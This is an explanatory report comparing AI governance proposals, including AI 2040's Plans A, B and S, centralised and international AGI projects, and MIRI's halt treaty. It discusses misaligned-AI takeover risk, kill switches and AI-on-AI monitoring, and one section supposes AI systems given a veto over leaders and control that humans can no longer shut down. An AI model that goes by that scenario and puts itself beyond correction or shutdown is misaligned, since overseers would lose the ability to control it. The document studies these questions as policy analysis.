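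The United States then sabotages China's AI programme to widen its lead, planning to spend the extra time on safety. The conflict moves from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, as each government fears that the other will reach superintelligence first. Nobody in the United States can overrule the president on the project, but by 2031 only bad options remain, and the president is under pressure to choose between handing the project over to AI systems and escalating towards war.

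*AI 2040* expresses "complicated feelings" about the plan. Done well, the plan might allow a longer slowdown than one company could achieve by using up its lead. But *AI 2040* describes the risk of war as high and rates even a good version "significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S". It also warns that a government might carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. The country would then face all the dangers of the race in Plan D, with more concentrated power and earlier escalation.

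In Eli Lifland's rough estimates, Plan B allows about three years between the automation of coding and AI capable of taking over if the sabotage includes physical attacks, and about two years if it does not, compared with a year and a half under the domestic regulation of Plan C+. Yet the same estimates put the chance of avoiding misaligned takeover at 50 per cent under Plan B and 45 per cent under C+, and the chance of a "great future" at 25 per cent under both. If he is right, sabotage gains time but adds enough other dangers to cancel most of the benefit. Five of the authors put the chance that something like Plan B happens at between 8 and 15 per cent.

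Plan B's offer to allies may also be less generous than it sounds, since joining an American-led coalition has not guaranteed access to frontier models. In late June 2026, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting their access to those models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

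### A centralised project with checks

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development. Her main proposal for making such a project less dangerous, if it happens, is a civilian-led board with binding authority from Congress.

The board would have to approve any training run at a new compute threshold and any use of a finished model for specified kinds of research. Engineers would present a safety case at each checkpoint, including the start of training, the first internal use of a model, and any expansion of its access to data or computers. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe.

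Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts as full members because the Manhattan Project did not give them that status. The four physicists who advised its Interim Committee had no vote, and the committee could ignore them. She prefers the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a precedent. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

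Passing a checkpoint would take a supermajority. If that meant two-thirds of a five-member board, four members would have to agree and any two could block. A president's party with three seats could not approve a model alone. Resuming training after a pause would also take a supermajority, so training would stay paused if the board were divided.

Stopping a run would be much easier. Any member of the technical staff could halt one through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it could manipulate people. The employee might have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams, and the board would decide if they could not resolve it. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power, so longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The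 president could also order an immediate halt.

Several other bodies would support the board:

- an internal audit team to test whether the safety methods work
- a separate risk team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint
- a geopolitics division to track rivals and plan for crises, including theft of the model or an attempted power grab inside the project
- a verification project, probably at a national laboratory, to develop ways of checking an international agreement

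The board would also set red lines on how much authority AI systems could have when they do research, and oversight would increase as they sped up that research. Without these red lines, a project could follow every rule on training runs and still let its AI systems make most of the decisions between runs.

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A president who had created the project to beat China might not accept a long pause. But the president could not lawfully cancel the board's powers by decree, because they would come from an act of Congress.

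The board would have authority over technical safety, while the president and other officials would decide what to do with an approved model. The design therefore guards better against takeover by a misaligned AI than against a president who wants to misuse an obedient one. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal does not address the wider problem of concentrated power, though she says it needs serious attention.

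### An Intelsat for AGI

Several governments could own a project together. The United States and its allies did this with Intelsat, which they founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. They set it up two years after Congress passed the necessary law, and it reached global coverage five years after that. Companies built the satellites under contract. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat shows how countries can share control of a strategic technology on terms the United States would accept.

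Votes depended on use of the system, estimated at first from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and its share could never fall below 50.5. Important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points, so some European votes were necessary. After 60 days without agreement, the extra requirement for budgets, contracts and launches dropped to 8.5 points, exactly what those three countries had. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

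Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement but warns that the details of its proposal are almost certainly wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries would vote.

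A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

Suppose the members have to decide whether to deploy a new model, which counts as a major decision. The table assumes that the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent equally and that countries hold and vote all the other shares.

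| Votes in favour | Founders in favour (6 needed) | Share of votes (66.7% needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 1 | 52% | Blocked |
| The United States and five other founders | 6 | 61.4% | Blocked |
| All nine founders | 9 | 67% | Passes |
| The United States, four other founders and every non-founder | 5 | 92.5% | Blocked |
| Everyone except the United States | 8 | 48% | Blocked |

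The United States can block deployment alone, and so can any four founders together. Countries outside the founding group hold 33 per cent between them, a third of a percentage point too little to stop something all nine founders want.

Sales to companies could weaken the two-thirds rule. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. Only the requirement for six founders would then restrain the United States.

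Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include starting or pausing a training run, so the United States could apparently do either by itself, as long as it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. The allies would have more say over a finished model than over whether to build it.

Forethought adds physical protections in case the United States ignores the votes. Half the data centres would be in other member countries, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to cooperate to unlock it. If one government tries to take over the project, these measures matter more than the voting shares, though the kill switches would have to keep working in data centres on that government's territory.

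Non-members in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the models, a share of the profits, and promises that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept that.

The satellite precedent may not hold when the members renegotiate. Intelsat's first agreement was temporary, and its replacement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The allies had accepted American control at first partly because everyone expected the US lead to shrink. Forethought's draft treaty also leaves permanent terms to be set within five years of AGI or by 2045. But AGI could make the United States much stronger, which would give it less reason to give up votes.

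Other proposals have different members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a public-private project led by the United States with its allies. A proposal published by LawAI would merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one. If the joint lab stayed at the frontier, neither country would need to fear that the other had better AI, as long as neither suspected the other of secretly running a more advanced project.

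### Private companies with owners around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, proposes leaving AGI development to one or more corporations, with shares owned by people in many countries. The corporations would have stronger corporate governance and some protection against expropriation, and would operate under government rules or in partnership with a government. States could add international agreements where feasible.

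Bostrom calls the model "very imperfect" but argues that it is more practical than a Manhattan Project or an Intelsat, especially if AGI is close. Stock markets and company law already exist, so a foreign investor could own part of the project without waiting for a treaty. Countries that expect to share the profits might also have less reason to start a rival project or attack the leader.

However, owning shares does not guarantee influence. Anthropic's public shareholders can profit from its growth but cannot outvote its founders, so selling the same shares in more countries would spread the profits but not the control. Even if all shares had equal votes, people with no savings would have no say unless somebody bought shares for them. Company managers and the government that regulates them would still make most of the decisions.

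Bostrom's proposal also does less than a merger to stop companies from racing. Several could still compete to reach AGI first, and shareholders might punish one that paused. Whether the proposal prevents a takeover by misaligned AI or a seizure of power would therefore depend heavily on the rules governments add.

### Fewer racers or a single point of failure

Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to its alternatives. Such a project would be more likely to have a monopoly than regulated private companies would, which would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. It would also constrain any one country more than a purely American project would. Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single democracy, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. A leader with authoritarian ambitions would have to overcome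 opposition from governments that mostly did not share them.

Competition continues after centralisation if major powers stay outside the project. In Plan B, merging the American labs turns a race between companies into a more dangerous contest between states. A monopoly also makes each mistake more serious. When several developers work separately, one may notice a danger that another has missed. In a single project, one faulty test could lead to the approval of every frontier system, and one theft could expose all the best work.

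A single project could improve or weaken security. A government can offer counterintelligence and physical protection that a company cannot, but an international project would give more people in more countries access to its secrets. It would probably also make decisions more slowly, and Forethought worries that bureaucratic incompetence could lead to an AI takeover.

A merged project is also an attractive target for anyone who wants power. No rival company would have comparable AI to detect or resist a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could refuse to approve a dangerous model, and Forethought's kill switches could stop a government from keeping one for itself, but Plan B has neither protection.

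Supporters of a merger usually assume that the project would use its lead to slow down. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that nobody else can keep up. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for being able to stop and start at critical moments. That is a good trade only if the people in charge do stop. If they use the larger lead to move faster, the world gets dangerous AI earlier and has fewer independent developers to challenge them.

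### How the US government could take control

A president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to monopolise the compute needed for frontier training, creating a national project without formally nationalising anything. The companies would keep their owners, but they could no longer train frontier models outside the government's project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

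Congress could settle much of the doubt by passing a law to take over the companies, but the Constitution would require the government to compensate their owners. Anthropic's value passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so buying the companies outright would be extremely expensive. A minority stake would cost less, but would give the government only the rights attached to its shares.

A president might still find a government takeover politically attractive. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argued that a takeover is the simplest promise a candidate could make to voters who dislike AI companies. The reader also doubted that a government convinced of the dangers of superintelligence would leave it in private hands. If so, a merger would become more likely as AI became more alarming, whether or not anyone had designed good checks for it by then.

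By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had used the Defense Production Act or any other law to take over a frontier developer. President Biden had made more limited use of the Act in a 2023 executive order, which required companies to report their plans for very large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His evaluation scheme and the White House Accord were voluntary.

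The directive of June 2026 went further than either, because Anthropic apparently had no choice but to disable its models. The directive applied to the use of finished models. Anthropic's ownership did not change, and the company continued training new models. The episode suggests that a government can decide who benefits from frontier AI well before it runs a project of its own.

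## The US–China agreement in AI 2040's Plan A

Plan A in *AI 2040* leaves frontier AI development with private companies and divides authority over them between the United States and China, whereas a merged project would put one government, or a group of allies, in charge. The two governments agree on how capable AI may become, and each inspects the other's data centres. They delay superintelligence by about ten years. AI Futures Project also wants AI research to become public and dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders.

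### A policy tested as a story

AI 2040 presents Plan A as a story because of a method the authors call scenario scrutiny. Someone proposing a policy writes a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, and notes where the story stops being plausible. According to Hamamoto, the authors argue that most AI policy proposals fail this test because the policy turns out to be less likely to work, or to work less neatly, than its supporters had admitted.

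The test led the authors to change Plan A. They had wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers, but then realised that a solid agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and they also changed their real-world policy priorities.

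Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten that the story's rule is that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would, including by trying to thwart the United States. The president's offer to China is therefore an assumption, but China's acceptance is a prediction, and readers can fairly judge it as one.

Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. The authors intended roughly that for the American side. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement objected more specifically that the story needs politicians to see AI and rivalry with China as one problem by 2028, when most would see two unrelated issues. If so, a president might regulate AI companies harshly without thinking to call Beijing.

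### Why China might accept

AI is the biggest issue in the story's 2028 election. The following year, the new president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes international cooperation. China's leaders are already debating job losses, social unrest and the danger of a rogue superintelligence. They also worry about what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

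*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, doubts that China would feel this threatened. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, but points out that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other products. A confident, rising power might not accept a very invasive agreement to avoid a defeat it did not expect.

One of the scenario's authors conceded that the case that China would accept a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but added that a United States losing its lead might want a deal more. This reply does not cover the case where both governments expect to win. They might discover their mistake only after an intelligence explosion had begun, and Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

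### Counting the chips

Each government can check the other's compliance without having to trust its word. In the first year, companies stop training new models but continue to run existing ones. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. The two governments also fit each other's data centres with devices that can confirm no new training is happening.

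In Hamamoto's account, the declarations start with companies that have bought more than 10,000 "H100-equivalents" (a measure based on the computing power of one Nvidia AI chip), about $100 million worth. Within a year, the declarations cover every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

Investigators cannot trace about 1 per cent of the compute sold, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images help them find half of it. For the rest, both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

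These figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so the missing 0.5 per cent would be about 1.4 million. Alexander assumes that 1.5 per cent is hidden, and reports the team's estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn that compute into a decisive advantage. The agreement can therefore survive some cheating for a limited time.

Alexander gives two more reasons for a time limit. Agreements decay, as when New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university laboratory's computers could train a dangerous model, inspectors could no longer hope to find every project.

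After the initial count, the governments move the chips to licensed data centres that both can audit, and inspectors at the factories make sure new chips go there too. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can control the supply by giving those companies orders. The heads of AI companies can no longer start a large training run on their own authority.

### The Consortium

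By the end of 2029, most of the world has joined the agreement, and the group becomes known as the Consortium. In 2030, it lets research restart under four principles:

- **Buy time:** slow down whenever necessary to be highly confident that AI is safe.
- **Total research transparency:** make almost all AI research public, but keep people's use of finished models private.
- **Diffuse AI broadly:** let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
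- **Reversibility:** improve AI mainly by using more compute, which governments can switch off, and less through new algorithms, which nobody can recall after a leak.

Transparency would weaken the AI companies' control of information. Officials would no longer have to rely on a company's own staff to explain its research, because rival companies, academics and members of the public could examine it too. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if they could not keep them secret. Secret projects could benefit from the same research, but AI 2040 accepts this risk because it considers poor regulation a greater concern than covert projects.

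The Consortium also agrees to divide compute and robots between the United States, China and the rest of the world. The table compares this division with the 2025 estimates of compute shares in *Blueprint for multinational AI development*.

| Who | Estimated share of AI compute, 2025 | Agreed share in Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 35% |
| China | 15% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 45% |

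The United States gives up more than half of its share of compute, but the amount it has still grows. In the story, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, more than 200 times the total implied by the early declarations. If the American share fell from 75 to 35 per cent over that time, the country's compute would grow about 100-fold, from 210 million H100-equivalents to 21 billion.

The rest of the world's share goes "primarily to nuclear powers and countries with datacenters or semiconductor manufacturing". Countries with none of these have little to bargain with. By 2035, each American adult receives about $1 million a year from fees for using compute and robots, while people elsewhere receive an average of $9,000. AI 2040 describes this gap as "a concession to political reality" rather than as fair.

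James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that the economy could grow by 50 per cent in a year, as it does in the scenario's 2032. AI 2040 acknowledges that its economic figures are uncertain. Much slower growth would leave governments with less to share and so less reason to stay in the agreement.

### The dispute over continual learning

In 2031, a Chinese company reports early progress in continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills on the job. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice. The method could be extremely valuable, but it would undermine the existing safety checks, which examine a model before its release and would miss any dangerous skills it learned afterwards. The method would also greatly help secret projects.

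China's regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to ban the method if the United States does too. Regulators then work out the details.

Public research influences this decision by giving American officials time to object, but only the two leaders can settle it. The ban covers only use of the method. The company's early results are already public, and a secret project could try to build on them.

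Under the general rule that the scenario draws from such disputes, a practice becomes illegal everywhere if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" broadly agree that it is unsafe. The LessWrong critique objects that this is only half of an agreement because it lacks dispute procedures like the World Trade Organization's, which are meant to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. Without such procedures, the critique argues, there is little reason to expect the Consortium to make wise decisions, even though it repeatedly does so in the story.

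One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author thought open research and mutual deterrence would be a significant improvement on the present even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. The critic answered that without procedures for resolving disagreements, the governments might never reach an agreement, since each would be putting its economy at its main rival's mercy.

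Adding a procedure might not help because, according to the critique, any rule acceptable to either Washington or Beijing would be unacceptable to the other. Suppose countries' votes were weighted by their agreed shares of compute, a system the scenario does not propose. The United States would need just over a third of the rest of the world's votes to win a majority without China, while China would need just over two-thirds to win without the United States. Several likely voters, including Britain, Germany and South Korea, are American allies, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse.

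The two governments could instead have agreed that any new training method would need approval from both. The US could then have blocked continual learning without a heated argument, but China could have blocked American methods in the same way, perhaps to protect its own companies.

In Plan A, the president accepts Chinese inspectors, whom the United States turns away in Plans B and C. That refusal defeats the negotiations in those two plans. Plan A avoids it because the scenario's ground rule is that America chooses well.

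The smaller members' influence over the Consortium is also uncertain. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says their membership is not strictly necessary because they can do little with AI alone. That fits poorly with a rule based on a majority of nations, unless the United States and China have nearly all the bargaining power.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

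By 2034, both countries have enough compute to start a very fast race if the agreement fails. Tom Davidson, co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, has criticised Plan A for building up this danger. One of the scenario's authors acknowledges that limiting compute more tightly could address the problem and would be easier to enforce.

Plan A's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction, an adaptation of nuclear deterrence in which each side threatens the other's data centres instead of its people. Each country builds its new data centres where the other's military could easily reach them, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. Zvi calls this a version of MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), an earlier proposal for deterrence through sabotage.

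If the agreement collapsed, American and Canadian forces would try to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China would destroy the chips before they were captured. The same would happen in reverse at the American data centres in Mongolia. A government thinking of breaking the agreement would therefore expect to lose much of the compute it needed to win the race that followed.

The LessWrong critic doubts that this would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it. A dangerous advance in AI would be harder to recognise, and experts might disagree about whether it had happened. A government might also trigger the destruction for other reasons. China could do so if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's, as could an unstable president in an unrelated quarrel.

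Monitoring devices could provide clear evidence of a secret training run in a licensed data centre. They would help less in a case like continual learning, where everyone knew what the company was doing but disagreed about the danger. The policy summary added in September 2026 describes the safeguard more simply, as "self-destruct switches" on data centres.

### Inspection and surveillance

According to the LessWrong critique, the monitoring system would let governments read what people send to AI systems and what they get back. If people came to rely on AI for business, engineering and political campaigns, this would expose almost everything they did.

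Plan A allows some use of AI without stored records but, according to the critique, strictly limits it. Worldwide, 100,000 H100-equivalents could run with full privacy, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic form of privacy, and up to 100 billion with none. At those limits, full privacy would cover about one-millionth of the compute. A ban on new advanced open-weight models would also stop people from running such models on machines outside the system.

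The scenario's author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C or D, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. The author also said that Plan A would still work without the ban on open weights and with much more private use.

These changes would ease the limits but leave governments free to ignore them. Each government can punish the other for secret training, but both might gain from dropping the privacy rules. One commenter argued that every plan for sharing power has a close variant in which those who carry it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always have reason to prefer it. The scenario's author answered that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that a consortium including some real democracies would be much less dangerous than a single global dictator.

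Another reader hoped that competition would protect privacy, because companies with similar models might attract customers by proving that they did not spy on their users. That would help only people whose governments let them choose such a company.

### Transferring authority to AI systems

From 2030 to 2035, the Consortium gradually allows more capable AI, stopping when AI equals the best human experts in every field. AI systems then do much of the research on how to make their successors trustworthy.

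People cannot yet be sure that these systems share their goals, so they rely mainly on containment. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards who search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the contained systems do and report suspicious behaviour to humans. Alexander does not expect these measures to contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes first.

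By 2040, regulators trust the best AI systems enough to begin loosening the limits. People hand over more institutions and equipment to them until they can no longer shut the systems down. The transfer includes control of the armed forces, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* (2026).

Alexander distinguishes between a "policy layer" of government, which people would still run, and a "sovereignty layer", which would pass to AI. The American president and China's leader would continue to make everyday decisions, but if someone attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. AI systems under Plan A would thus have a veto over the leaders, whereas the final AI system in *AI 2027* serves a committee.

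The two countries might still settle their differences by bargaining. Alexander expects each country to give its AI systems its own values or let companies and individuals choose them, and he expects the systems to negotiate over any conflicts. He would also let the systems influence the pace of development. If they said making superintelligence safe would take until 2100, he thinks people should wait.

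The transfer gives up the reversibility that governments had protected since 2030. It would also happen just as they faced the risk of the agreement falling apart, so they might persuade themselves that the AI systems were ready. AI 2040 estimates a 19 to 30 per cent chance of misaligned takeover even if the world follows Plan A.

### Starting with American companies

In the story, the agreement with China comes before serious regulation at home. In August 2026, the authors wrote that in reality "it may be good to start with domestic regulation" and then expand it into international coordination. Hamamoto lists four tentative options:

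- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of compute for serving customers (perhaps 70 per cent) and for transparent safety work (perhaps 25 per cent)
- a limit on how capable a model can be if companies use it to automate AI research
- a maximum level of risk, enforced by independent assessors

If the government imposed both minimum shares of compute, only 5 per cent would remain for other work, including research to make AI more capable. Company heads could still choose their projects, but they could not use most of their compute to race for more capable AI.

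Kokotajlo suggested a less severe limit to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He cited estimates that leading companies use about half of their compute for AI research and development, and argued for cutting this to about 10 per cent. The rest could go to customers and safety research. He also recommended much greater transparency. He warned that the race could concentrate power and make a world war more likely, according to the Turkish news report *ABD Senatosunda uzmanlar, süper zeka yarışının tehlikelerine karşı uyardı* (2026).

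The United States could slow its own AI development first, without China's consent. Kokotajlo expects this to slow China too, according to *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026). But a long American slowdown would give Chinese developers time to catch up through their own research.

A reader of the LessWrong critique warned that if the United States adopted Plan A alone, including open research, China could use the published research to build systems that Americans had rejected as too dangerous. None of the four domestic options, as Hamamoto describes them, requires companies to publish all their research, so they would reveal less to China.

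The September summary recommends that the US government track compute, enforce its existing export controls and fund research on verification, none of which needs China's agreement. The research would also prepare for a later deal.

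## A global halt by treaty

Under Plan A, companies keep improving AI until it matches the best human experts, while inspectors watch. Researchers at MIRI want governments to stop much earlier and wait, perhaps for decades, until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely. Their draft treaty would give most of the power to two governments.

### MIRI's tree of four futures

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of four futures, and one can turn into another. Light-touch regulation, the closest to the present, could lead to a US national project or to a standoff in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI. A halt could follow any of these three, or governments could pursue one directly.

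The tree includes only paths that avoid catastrophe. It shows who might be in charge on those paths, but it gives no probabilities, so readers can't use it to tell which branch is most likely to succeed.

Barnett and Scher argue for the halt largely by ruling out the alternatives. They think humans would lose control of near-term superintelligence by default, and that learning to align it may take decades. A national project would have to keep its lead, avoid war, stop its technology from spreading and control an intelligence explosion, all before the alignment research was finished. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the argument adds that even if the United States won the race, the AI systems would end up with the power. Barnett and Scher think light-touch regulation would be unstable because governments will want more control as AI gains military importance. Sabotage restrains rivals only while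 each can detect and disrupt the other's work in time.

A reader who expects alignment to take only a few years could accept most of these criticisms and still prefer Plan A.

In the halt scenario, governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere. They then decide separately whether to use it, so a government that doubts the need for a halt could still help build it. MIRI suggests that an AI disaster might persuade governments to agree to a short pause, during which they would prepare a long moratorium. It also warns that a catastrophe might come without an earlier disaster to alert them.

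Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. A single international project, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, might eventually resume development, but they mostly defer that question.

### Two founders with a veto each

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that any country could join. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that runs it. The council would set policy and appoint the director-general of a technical body, and both countries would have to agree to its decisions. The council could add members later and invite other governments to its debates.

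The council is small because few countries can build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, it might take a couple of years for anyone else to catch up. The founders therefore need other countries to follow the rules but don't need to give them a vote.

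Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, might not be a party to the treaty. The draft's commentary suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the rules and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material.

### Limits on training

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual calculations. The table shows how long each amount would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than that. A big data centre could stay where it is, but the owner of a few dozen chips might have to move them into a monitored facility.

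| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions | More than ten weeks |

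DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would forbid a new training run even half that size, although companies could keep selling access to the models they already had.

The technical body could propose new limits, or exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either founder could veto them. In an emergency, the director-general could change the limits alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. An urgent tightening that China or the United States opposed would therefore last 30 days at most.

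### Who inspects whom

A French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would have to show the technical body its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom could refuse. The French government would have no equivalent power over a training run in California.

The founders would be harder to inspect against their will. Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. Either could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

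The draft relies more on the two countries' own intelligence agencies to catch cheating by a founder. The technical body must share everything it learns with both countries, and neither may interfere with the other's satellites. Members must also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. AI researchers, who now have little leverage beyond persuasion and the threat to quit, could then take evidence of a secret project to a foreign government under the treaty's protection.

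### Who decides which research to forbid

A limit on computing would not stop AI from advancing, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen chips, too few to require monitoring, could then train it in a week instead of two years.

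The treaty would restrict research on cheaper or more powerful ways to train general-purpose AI, and on better AI chips. It would not restrict work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. A division of the technical body would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Every member country would have a representative in the division, but either founder could veto its decisions.

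Each government would punish its own offenders. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They are less confident about monitoring research outside today's methods, which might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

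*Why a research ban?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls the need for a research ban "very bad news". Without one, it argues, people might become able to train powerful AI on consumer hardware. Governments could then police AI only through much harsher measures, which would also fail sooner.

### Countries outside the treaty

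A country that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though it could still rent monitored chips in member countries.

It could also face force. A member with credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. The member would have to try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, except in an emergency. It would not need the council's permission, but the council would review the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate, but a country that never joined would not be bound by that promise. This clause is the best reason to doubt Barnett and Scher's view that a halt carries a low risk of war.

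A country that left the treaty would gain little freedom. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions later. Members might be able to enforce this against a small country, but hardly against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let these two founding members shut off each other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

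### The power to end the halt

The treaty has no expiry date. The two founders could amend any part of it by agreement, while other members could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Either founder could therefore prolong the halt even if every other government wanted to end it. Together, the founders could end it over the objections of all other governments, or end it gradually by letting the training limits rise. Any new council member would also get a veto, which would make the halt harder to lift.

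Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- alignment researchers have succeeded for years at solving the problems they set themselves
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored project is ready to do the work cautiously

None of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles, so the council could ignore them. The draft also doesn't name a body to judge whether experts agree. Leaders might also want to resume development for a worse reason, the fear that a secret project will reach superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues foresee them weighing that danger against the danger of scrapping the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

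### AI 2040's Plan S

Plan S in *AI 2040* is a scenario about a similar halt, meant to stop frontier research worldwide by 2030. Data centres stay open and existing AI systems keep running, but nobody may train more capable ones or work on better algorithms. The United States and China station auditors in each other's projects and track advanced chips. China agrees for much the same reasons as in Plan A.

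In the story, computer scientists come to see research on better algorithms much as biologists see human cloning. AI progress slows at least tenfold, so a decade brings at most a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

*AI 2040* ranks Plan S near Plan A, well above sabotage or a race, because Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong. But the paper expects AI companies to oppose it fiercely and says the agreement would plausibly collapse within a decade. The world might then be better prepared to start again, but it might also be at war, or have so much spare compute that AI would leap ahead as soon as training resumed. If the halt held, the paper suggests, its next stage would probably look much like Plan A.

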